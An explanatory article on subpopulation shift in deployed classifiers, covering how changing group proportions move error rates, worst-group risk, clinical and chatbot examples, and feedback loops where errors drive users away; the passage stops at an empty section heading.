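# Subpopulation shift in deployed classifiers and how to detect and correct it

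## What subpopulation shift is

Subpopulation shift is a change, between training and use, in the proportions of the groups a classifier handles, while each group still looks as it did in training. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a message or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on examples whose correct labels they know, but the new cases it is used on often contain the groups in different proportions. For example, a clinic may use an eye-screening program mostly on older patients when its training data came mostly from younger ones. Similarly, a university may install a spam filter that was trained on a lot of office mail and a little student mail.

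As a result, the overall error rate can rise or fall even though the program is the same and makes mistakes on each group as often as before. Someone who watches only the monthly error rate may see it climb, look for a software fault or a change in the patients, and find neither.

Researchers treat subpopulation shift as one case of dataset shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines dataset shift as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. This means that some combinations of input and correct label occur more or less often in use than in training. Textbook methods assume that this distribution stays the same.

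### The mixture model

A group, or subpopulation, is a set of cases that share an attribute (patients over 70), a label (fraudulent payments) or a combination of the two (fraudulent payments made by phone). Let P_k stand for the distribution of cases inside group k: how often each combination of input and correct label occurs among its members. Let α_k be the group's share of the training data and β_k its share of the cases in deployment. Then

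P_train = Σ α_k P_k

P_deploy = Σ β_k P_k

where each set of shares adds up to one. The same P_k appears in both lines, and that is the central assumption. Drawing a case takes two steps, first picking a group according to the shares and then picking a case from inside that group, and only the first step differs between training and deployment. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, define the shift this way. So do Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Koh and colleagues add a condition: every group in the deployment data must also have appeared in training.

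A fixed P_k is a stronger requirement than we need to calculate error rates. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) require only that the expected loss in each group stay the same. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. The topics of student mail may change every term, which breaks the strict definition, but the calculations below still hold if the spam filter continues to get 20% of that mail wrong.

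Whether a change counts as subpopulation shift also depends on how finely the groups are divided. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of patient, with error rates of 10% and 30%, and nobody records which kind each patient is. The group's error rate is 20%. If the harder kind grows to three quarters of the group, the rate rises to 25%. This changes the distribution inside the group, so it counts as subpopulation shift only if the two kinds are treated as separate groups. But the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) models cases with N yes-or-no attributes, which gives 2^N groups. Ten attributes therefore give 1,024 groups, many of which will hold few cases or none.

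### How the mix moves the error rate

Write R_k for the group risk, here the classifier's error rate on group k. The overall error rate is the average of the group risks, weighted by the shares: Σ α_k R_k on the training mix and Σ β_k R_k in deployment. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in overall error = Σ (β_k − α_k) R_k

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. The table shows its results on 1,000 cases as the mix of the two groups varies.

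| Share of A / share of B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 45 | 20 | 6.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 30 | 80 | 11% |
| 98% / 2% | 49 | 4 | 5.3% |

If the training mix was 90/10 and the deployment mix is 60/40, the overall error rises by 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 4.5 percentage points, from 65 wrong answers per thousand people to 110. The error rate within each group stays the same, at 5% for A and 20% for B. A shift in the opposite direction, to 98/2, lowers the overall error to 5.3%. That would look like a better product, but the only change is that group B makes up a smaller share of users, which can happen if its members give up on the product and leave.

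With more than two groups, a big change in the mix need not do much. Kim and colleagues split the change in error into a product of

- the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share, or the fraction of cases that would have to change group to turn one mix into the other;
- the gap between the highest and the lowest group risk;
- an alignment factor between −1 and 1, positive if the mix moves towards groups with higher risk and negative if it moves towards groups with lower risk.

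The product of the first two factors is the largest possible change in the overall error rate, in either direction. With two groups that have different error rates, the alignment factor is always 1 or −1, so the change is always that large. With three groups, the alignment factor can be zero. Suppose the groups' error rates are 5%, 12.5% and 20%, and their shares of cases go from 60/30/10 to 65/20/15. The middle group's share falls by 10 percentage points, and the other two gain 5 points each. These gains offset each other and the overall error rate stays at 8.75%, so a steady error rate does not prove that the mix is unchanged.

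In published results, risk differs enough between groups for a shift in their proportions to matter. Koh and colleagues report a classifier that recognises land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Its overall accuracy would fall by 2.25 percentage points for every ten percentage points of the data that shifted from the Americas to Africa.

The same shift can even lower one performance measure and raise another. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in images of the retina. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it identified, ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. It was less accurate on patients who also had other conditions than on the rest (0.90 against 0.94),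 but more sensitive (0.82 against 0.58). If a clinic saw more of these patients, the classifier's accuracy there would fall and its sensitivity would rise.

All of this holds for one fixed model. Training on a different mix would change the R_k, because average-loss training, the standard method, minimises the mean loss over the training data and so gives most weight to the largest groups. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups and a misleading feature that always agrees with the label in the first group and always contradicts it in the second. If the first group makes up a share ρ of the training data, the correlation between feature and label is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.9. As ρ rises above one half, the second group's risk minus the first's never decreases. In their simulation with four groups, the two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, and the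 model averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst of them.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The older names for distribution shifts describe changes in inputs and labels without reference to groups. Let x be an input and y its correct label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between input and label, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

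In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label, p(x | y), stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of infection. Prevention makes cases rarer, but people who catch the disease show the same signs as before.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), as when a bank widens its definition of fraud and a payment it would have labeled honest yesterday is labeled fraud today. Both 2025 papers also require the input frequencies to stay the same.

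A change in group shares can take any of these forms, depending on how group, input and label are connected. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions. If the group affects the label only through the input, a change in shares is a covariate shift. Suppose a company's mail goes to two departments, and the text of a message determines whether it is spam, whichever department receives it. More mail to the sales department then changes how often each text appears, but not whether a given text is spam. If the group affects the input only through the label, a change in shares is a label shift. In the simplest case, the groups are the labels, and α_k and β_k are the label frequencies.

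Often the group affects both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe two hospitals whose patients differ in their social circumstances, which influence their health outcomes as well as what their records contain. The relation of label to input across all the patients is then an average over groups,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, k) p(k | x)

and the last factor, the probability that a patient with record x belongs to group k, moves with the shares. Suppose a persistent cough is equally common in groups A and B, but 10% of the coughing patients in A have a certain disease and 50% of those in B do. At shares of 90/10, 14% of all coughing patients have the disease. At 60/40, 26% do. Nothing has changed inside either group, and yet the right probability for the very same record has nearly doubled. If the two groups' records look alike in every other respect too, the inputs do not change in frequency at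 all, and to anyone who cannot see the groups this is a concept shift in the strict sense.

Real examples can be hard to classify. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* illustrates covariate shift with a blood glucose device that is trained on younger obese men and then used on older men who are not obese. This is covariate shift only if men with the same readings have the same chance of diabetes in both groups. If age affects that chance and the device does not record age, the relationship between input and label has also changed.

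The form of the shift determines what unlabelled data can reveal. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only the cases they are confident about. In one test, a change in label frequencies cut the precision of the answers to 0.753. Exact reweighting for the new frequencies brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the cases. When the relation between inputs and labels changed but the inputs did not, the inputs contained no information that could be used to correct for the shift.

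### Why no single input need look unusual

Flagging individual cases that look unlike the training data misses a subpopulation shift. Koch and colleagues explain that each image from the new population resembles images from a group already in the training data, so no image is an outlier.

Under the mixture model, the ratio of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training is a weighted average of the ratios β_k/α_k, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. When the mix goes from 90/10 to 60/40, those ratios are about 0.67 for A and 4 for B, so no input becomes more than four times as common, and none is new. One patient from group B is unremarkable, since one in ten training cases came from that group. Noticing the shift takes a count of many cases, such as finding 400 patients from group B in 1,000 when the training mix would give about 100.

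This reasoning gets weaker as a group gets rarer in the training data. If B made up 0.5% of the training data and 40% of the deployment data, the ratio would be 80, and B's inputs would be effectively new to the classifier. Koch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared whole batches of retinal images, where shifts towards the ethnic groups that were rarer in the original data were easier to detect.

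### Four basic types

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort subpopulation shifts by what is out of proportion in the training data. They divide an input into core features, which really determine the label, and attributes a, such as the background of a photograph or the language of a message, which do not. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into

p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y) / p(x_core)] × [p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core)] × p(y)

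They assume that the first factor, the evidence from the core features, is the same in training and in use. Problems can come from the attribute factor and the label frequency p(y).

A spurious correlation is an attribute that is correlated with a label in the training data but not after deployment. An expense checker may learn to treat taxi receipts as a sign of fraud because most of the fraud in its training year involved taxis. When the company sells its cars and honest employees start taking taxis, the group of honest taxi receipts grows, and the checker flags many of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study this effect. It consists of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land,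 so a classifier can score well by using the background.

Attribute imbalance means that some attribute is rare in the training data, whatever the label. A program that sorts customers' messages by topic may have been trained on 95% English and 5% Spanish messages, with the same mix of topics in both languages. Its predictions will tend to be less confident for Spanish messages, and the company will notice this when it opens a branch in Madrid and receives more of them.

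Class imbalance means that one label is rare in the training data. If only 1% of payments there are fraudulent, the classifier tends to label doubtful cases "honest". On a website where 10% are fraudulent, it lets too many fraudulent payments through.

Yang and colleagues define these three relative to a test set without the imbalance. Deployment data are not guaranteed to be balanced, and may well be more imbalanced than the training data. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition that suits a deployed classifier better. It defines an attribute shift or class shift as any difference in attribute or class frequencies between training and test data.

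The last type, attribute generalisation, covers groups that are absent from the training data. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ask whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when all the dogs it has seen were poodles and terriers. They call this subpopulation shift too, but it stretches the definition. Koh and colleagues call it domain generalisation, and the separate name is useful because, when α_k is zero, the training data offer no way to measure R_k, reweighting existing examples cannot make up for the missing ones, and the argument that every input is familiar no longer holds. Most of the standard models that Santurkar and colleagues tested lost more than 30% in accuracy on the unseen groups, while human annotators lost little. As Koh and colleagues point out, though, a group may be present in training at a very low frequency, and then neither name fits well.

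Six of the twelve datasets that Yang and colleagues examined show more than one type of subpopulation shift, and Waterbirds shows every type except attribute generalisation. Researchers can also disagree about which type a dataset shows. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" are unusually common in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. Sagawa and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation, whereas Yang and colleagues list the dataset under attribute imbalance only. Yang and colleagues found that existing training methods help against some types and not others, so labelling a dataset by type has some practical use, but the label is a judgement about the data and can be wrong.

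### The worst mix and the worst-served group

Developers seldom know the future shares β_k. They can still ask how bad the overall error could get under any mix whatever, and the answer is short:

max over all mixes β of Σ β_k R_k = max over all groups k of R_k

The overall error is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest group risk. It equals that risk when the group with the highest risk has all the weight. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument using linear programming. The possible mixes of groups form a simplex, which for three groups is a triangle with one group at each corner. The error is linear in the group shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where a single group makes up the whole population.

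In the example with groups A and B, the worst mix is B alone, which gives an error of 20%. Overall accuracy will therefore not fall below the worst-group accuracy of 80%, whatever the mix of A and B. Average accuracy gives no such guarantee. With standard training on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour classifier reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

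*ProME* (2026) judges whether a model is usable by its performance on the weakest group alone. That is too strict for many deployments. A hospital that knows from its catchment area that group B will never exceed 40% of its patients faces a worst-case error of 11%, and planning for 20% may reduce accuracy on its actual patients. Sagawa and colleagues similarly argue that robust training over too broad a set of distributions prepares the model for implausible ones.

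The floor can also be too optimistic, because it covers only mixes of the named groups. If the classifier's error rate is 10% on half of group B's patients and 30% on the other half, its average for the group is 20%. A population drawn entirely from the harder half would have an error rate of 30%, ten points above the supposed worst case.

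## Finding the outside causes that change who and what a model sees

Changes in group shares can be external or caused by the classifier. An external change would have happened even if nobody had deployed the classifier. For example, a town's population ages whether or not the local clinic uses a program to screen eyes. The program itself causes a change if patients stop coming because it keeps sending them for needless examinations.

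The people responsible for a classifier can often see an external change coming, and their job is to adapt the model to it. But if the model's own errors are driving a group away, retraining on the new mix of data can make matters worse by giving that group even less weight.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of causes under three headings: technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Nearly all of them are external, but the last entry covers changes that the AI system induces, such as radiologists relying too heavily on mammography software and becoming worse at detecting disease.

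### Why the inputs are not enough

Suppose a service has 800 users in group A and 200 in group B, and each user sends one message a month. A month later, 90% of the messages come from A and 10% from B. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| What happened | A: stayed + joined | B: stayed + joined | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors drove B's users away | 720 + 180 | 80 + 20 | 90% / 10% |
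| An advertisement attracted A's users | 720 + 900 | 180 + 0 | 90% / 10% |

A group's share of messages can rise by the same amount because more of its members arrive or because members of other groups leave. If the messages within each group are the same as before, a sample of 1,000 messages will look the same in both cases, and no statistical test on that sample can tell them apart. Counts of arrivals and departures by group can distinguish the two cases.

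However, such counts do not show why people left. Group B may be students who leave in June because term is over. Knowing when a change began helps narrow down its cause. The model cannot have caused a change that began before its release, and a change that began with a school holiday or a price rise has another obvious explanation.

Comparison with sites that do not use the model helps more. Suppose patients over 70 fall from 30% to 22% of cases at a hospital with the model, and from 30% to 25% at a similar hospital without it. Outside causes then account for about five of the eight points, and the model may account for the other three. This assumes that the two hospitals would have changed alike without the model, which their earlier records can support but not prove.

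Faulty records can also look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, but also when a database error fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros. The researchers simulated both. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resembled the new inputs. After the simulated fall in listening, the estimate was off by 0.01. After the database error, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

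Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that when the relation between inputs and labels changes, the cause may be a new mechanism, a hidden group whose share has changed, or a change in which cases enter the records, and each needs a different remedy. A team can narrow the search with *dashi*, an open-source library by Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) that compares batches of data by date and by site. The comparison shows when and where a change began, but the team still has to find out why.

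### New sites and new countries

Releasing a model at a new site can change its whole mix of cases in a day. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, lists several documented cases of models performing worse at new sites. CC-Cruiser, a cataract diagnosis program, was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study and less than 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. A model that predicts the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where its developers built it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These overall figures combine the effect of a different mix with any rise in error within groups, and separating the two requires results for each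 group.

Results by group from the old site are a poor substitute for results from the new one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined chest X-ray classifiers using six datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Group shares differ a lot between the datasets. Patients aged 80 or over make up 15.1% of the Boston dataset and 5.1% of the Hanoi dataset, where 21.8% of patients are 18 or younger.

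The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, some to detect one of three conditions and some to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. They compared how often the models missed illness in different groups of patients. For enlarged hearts, standard models' miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Training methods designed to remove such gaps could close this one on the Boston data with little loss of overall performance.

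The improvement often failed to carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, using 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but it was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It was −0.50 for collapsed lungs when patients were grouped by both sex and race, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The problem is easy to miss because overall performance did carry over.

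The sites also differed in how common the diseases were and in the images themselves, so more changed than the mix of groups. The formula Σ β_k R_k still gives the right error rate at a new site, but only with group risks measured there. Developers with no data from the new site have one clue from Yang and colleagues, who found that the models that were fairest at other sites were often those whose internal features held the least information about patients' demographics.

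### Ageing and migration

Ageing changes a clinic's patient mix slowly. If people over 70 gain half a percentage point of the clinic's patients each year, and the classifier errs on 20% of them and 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate rises by 0.075 points a year, or 0.75 points in ten years. Ageing therefore cannot explain an error rate that jumps within a month. Migration can act faster at a single clinic, for instance when a migrant reception centre opens nearby.

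Treatments and record-keeping also change over a decade, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of population changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Its developers trained it on patients from 2008–2010. Per 100 patients in 2017–2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010. Those figures combine the effects of every cause. In a case that Finlayson and colleagues cite, predictions of cardiovascular risk gradually became less accurate, and the best explanation was the spread of statins. Retraining for an older population would not have addressed that cause.

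### An epidemic and a sepsis alert

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that alerted staff to patients who might have sepsis. The model came from Epic Systems, a maker of medical record software. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, give the primary account. They write that changes in the patients' demographics led to spurious alerts, and that the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis had fundamentally changed.

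On that account, the case goes beyond a change in the shares of familiar groups, because the training data contained no patients with COVID-19.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how much the alerts increased. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. For eight weeks before that date, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients a day. Three weeks after it, the model flagged 21%. The hospitals then had 35% fewer patients (6,634, down from 10,159) but 43% more alerts a day (1,363, up from 953).

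The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and so had fewer patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the percentage only to about 14%, and it could not have added 410 alerts a day. The added alerts came from patients who were sicker, or whose data resembled those of patients with sepsis.

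It is unclear how many of the alerts were false. Wong and colleagues say that Michigan paused them after nurses reported too many, but did not measure their accuracy. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied patients who tested positive for the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022, and found sepsis associated with it in 28.2% of their hospital stays. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, though hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. The model was also weak. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in an external validation at a large academic centre, it had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Pausing the alerts was a reasonable decision about workload, but we can't tell from it how much accuracy the model lost because of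 the pandemic.

### New equipment and new referral rules

A new device can change the inputs even when the patients stay the same. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* (Ruchonnet-Métrailler, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) reviews a test in which Kevat and colleagues used one lung-sound model with two digital stethoscopes. Sensitivity was 90% with one stethoscope and 80% with the other, and specificity was 97% with both. The test involved only 25 children, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

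If both devices appear in the training data, they can serve as groups. Taking those figures at face value, if a clinic cut its use of the better device from 80% of recordings to 20%, sensitivity would fall from 88% to 82%. A device absent from the training data needs its own test. Software can have the same effect. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data management system, because the new system recorded the same measurements differently. Changing how the model received its data solved the problem.

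Referral rules determine which patients a model sees. Butler and colleagues imagine a lung cancer screening programme that begins inviting people from a wider range of ages and people who have never smoked. The programme would find more cancers before patients had lost weight, so weight loss would be less useful to a model as a warning sign. Patients can also change who the model sees without any new rule. After publicity about the actress Angelina Jolie, more people referred themselves for genetic tests for breast cancer risk.

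Payment rules can change the labels too. When US health authorities introduced new billing codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals recording sepsis in milder cases would explain both changes, whereas a sudden rise in illness would not.

### Growth beyond the first users

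A service's first users are rarely typical of later ones. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is the best-documented example. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that about 80% of its weekly users had traditionally male names in early 2023, a few months after launch. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, typically feminine names rose from 37% of the users' names OpenAI could classify in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that uses changed too, with messages unrelated to work growing from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

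The mix of ChatGPT users has kept changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These figures exclude organisation-managed accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that the age data cover only users who stated their age.

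A classifier that screens such messages for abuse would have been exposed to all these changes. Suppose it misclassifies 2% of English messages and 6% of messages in other languages. If the share of messages in other languages rises from 40% to 55%, its overall error rate rises by 0.6 percentage points.

This growth is external to the classifier, even where the company caused it by adding languages or cheaper plans. It is no longer wholly external if the classifier drives some of the newcomers away by wrongly blocking messages.

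Early users in a new country can also differ from later ones. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) finds relatively more use for schooling in low- and middle-income countries, and suggests that students there may have adopted the technology first. A team that trains on the first months of data from such a country may be training mostly on students' messages.

User growth and seasonal changes can alter a model's inputs at the same time, so their effects are easy to confuse. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot service, rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. New casual users explain some of this, but students in some countries were also on holiday in February. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would remove much of the seasonal effect.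 Usage also varies within the week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) put personal use at about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

Newcomers may also get worse results. In the March report, people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. The earlier users may have done better because they had more experience, or because people who had tried the service and given up were no longer in the data.

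### Listing expected changes before release

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team of clinical and technical staff watch for planned changes and prepare the affected models for them. This work takes time, and no team will foresee every change. A short version of the process has five steps.

1. Record the current share and error rate of each group.
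2. List the events planned or likely in the next year, with dates: new sites, equipment, software updates, referral and payment rules, holidays, marketing campaigns.
3. For each event, estimate the new shares and calculate the change in overall error. Mark the events that may change cases inside a group, such as a new scanner, because the calculation does not cover them.
4. Start logging the date, site, device, model version, and arrivals and departures by group. Keep a comparison site without the model if possible.
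5. At each new site, run the model silently first, without showing staff its output, and check its error rate on each group.

For example, suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and its model's error rates are 5% for group A and 20% for group B. If the clinic opens a second site with 500 patients a month, 300 of them in group B, that group's share would rise from 10% to 27%, and the expected overall error rate from 6.5% to 9%. If the silent run at the second site then finds a 30% error rate for group B, the forecast rises to 11%, and the clinic learns this before the model has affected anyone's care there.

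## Working out how departing users change group proportions

When a classifier's errors drive people away, its team can estimate how much each group's share of users will change. The estimate requires the number of people in each group who use the service now, the fraction of them who will stay and the number who will join. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) uses these quantities to model a service whose owners retrain the classifier each period on data from current users. Its main example is a speech recogniser that often mishears people with a minority accent, loses some of them as users and so has fewer of their recordings to learn from.

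### The retention model

Let λ_k be the number of users in group k, R_k the group risk and b_k the number of new arrivals per period. The retention rate ν is the fraction of the group's users who stay for the next period. It depends on the group's risk, and falls as the risk rises. Then

next period's users = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

The simplest retention rule is ν = 1 − R. If the classifier errs on 20% of a group's cases, 20% of the group leaves each period, as if every user had one case per period and quit after an error. If b_k users arrive each period and the error rate R_k stays fixed, the group stops growing or shrinking at b_k/R_k users, when departures equal arrivals.

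Suppose 100 people a month join each of groups A and B, and the classifier has an error rate of 5% for A and 20% for B. Group A settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000 users and group B at 100/0.20 = 500. B makes up half the newcomers but eventually only a fifth of the users. The table shows a service that starts with 100 users in each group.

| Month | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
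| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 973 | 473 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 24 | 1,445 | 498 | 26% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 1,912 | 500 | 21% | 8.1% |
| Long run | 2,000 | 500 | 20% | 8.0% |

The overall error rate falls by more than a third, although the classifier has not improved for anyone.

When equal numbers join both groups, B's long-run share is R_A/(R_A + R_B), so it depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Halving both rates, to 2.5% and 10%, would double the number of users in each group but leave B's share at 20%. To raise B's share to 30% while A's error rate stayed at 5%, the team would have to cut B's error rate to about 11.7%.

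Now suppose retraining changes the error rates to 4% for A and 25% for B. Group A then settles at 2,500 users and B at 400, and B's share falls to about 14%. The overall error rate improves again, to 6.9%, while B's members get worse service.

### Fixed points and stability

Whether retraining would make that change depends on the proportions of A and B at the time. This example assumes that only these two versions are possible and that average-loss training selects the one with fewer errors on current users. The new version is one percentage point more accurate on A and five points less accurate on B, so it has the lower overall error only if A has more than five times as many users as B, which means B's share is below one sixth.

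With the old version, B's share settles at 20%, above one sixth, so retraining keeps the old version. With the new version, the share settles at 14%, below one sixth, so retraining keeps the new one. Each of these mixes is a fixed point because a classifier trained on it causes arrivals and departures that reproduce it. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow.

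Both fixed points here are stable, but a large enough disturbance can move the service from one to the other. Suppose B loses 110 of its 500 users because of an outage, which cuts its share to 16.3%. If the company retrains that month, it gets the version that errs on 25% of B's cases, and B never recovers. If it waits a month, B grows back to 412 users and a share of 17%, and retraining keeps the old version.

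Hashimoto and colleagues work through a case in which an equal split between two groups is unstable. The "classifier" is a single number θ. Each user has a value, −1 in one group and 1 in the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and that value. With equal groups, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. The retention rate is ν = e^(−loss), so about 37% of each group stays. Equal numbers of new users join each group, so the split remains equal.

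But suppose that the group at 1 happens to reach 51% of users.

1. Retraining moves θ to the new average, 0.02.
2. The loss falls to 0.96 for the larger group and rises to 1.04 for the smaller one.
3. The larger group keeps 38.3% of its users and the smaller group 35.3%.
4. After equal numbers of newcomers have joined, the larger group has 51.1% of users.

The imbalance grows by about 10% per period and doubles about every seven periods. If θ had stayed at 0, both groups would have kept 37% of their users, and the equal numbers of newcomers would have shrunk the imbalance to about a third of its size in one period. Retraining therefore makes the equal split unstable.

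The general result covers K groups of equal size and equal risk R, and any strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curve is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The equal split is unstable if

ρ > K × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function. The number ρ measures how strongly a small change in the mix makes retraining trade one group's loss against another's. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of the groups' losses and the curvature of the average loss. In the example, the slopes at θ = 0 are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ = (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2 × (1 − e^(−1))/e^(−1), or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the equal split is unstable.

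After a disturbance, θ drifts towards the larger group's value. That group's loss approaches zero, so almost all of its members stay and the group grows without limit. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, and at that loss fewer than 2% of its members stay. The smaller group never disappears, because newcomers keep arriving, but its share tends towards zero.

The equal split does not always become less stable when users leave more readily. If ν = e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users stay each period at the equal split, and newcomers, who join the groups in equal numbers, restore the balance faster than retraining can upset it. If users are very tolerant, with ν = e^(−loss/100), the equal split is unstable again, but an imbalance takes about 70 periods to double.

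Using plain distance instead of squared distance as the loss in Hashimoto and colleagues' setup makes the best θ jump to the larger group's value as soon as that group has one more user than the other. No retention function can then make the equal split stable.

They also prove that a group's share stays above a chosen floor if its risk stays below a certain ceiling. With ν = 1 − R, the ceiling is

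(1 − ν_max) × (the group's share of new arrivals) / (the floor)

where ν_max is an upper limit on every group's retention rate. If the limit is 96%, arrivals are equal and the floor is 20%, the group's error rate must not exceed 10%. The proof also assumes that the group starts above the floor and that the service is not already larger than its arrivals could sustain. The researchers concede that the condition is hard to check in practice, since few companies know their retention function.

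### A simulation with two clusters

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated classifier for two clusters of points. One straight boundary separates the labels well in both clusters, but the best boundary for one cluster alone does no better than chance on the other. Each round, they added 1,000 users to each cluster, removed users according to the retention rate ν = 1 − R, and retrained the classifier.

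At first, the classifier was about equally accurate on both clusters. Random fluctuations then gave one cluster slightly more data, and retraining moved the decision boundary in that cluster's favour. In most runs, accuracy on the minority cluster fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the data came from that cluster. Under distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains for the worst of a set of possible distributions, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

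Three hundred rounds would take 25 years for a service that retrains monthly and ten months for one that retrains daily, but few people reconsider every day whether to keep using a product. The clusters are also an extreme case, since most real groups have more in common than two sets of points that pull the boundary in different directions.

### The autocomplete experiment

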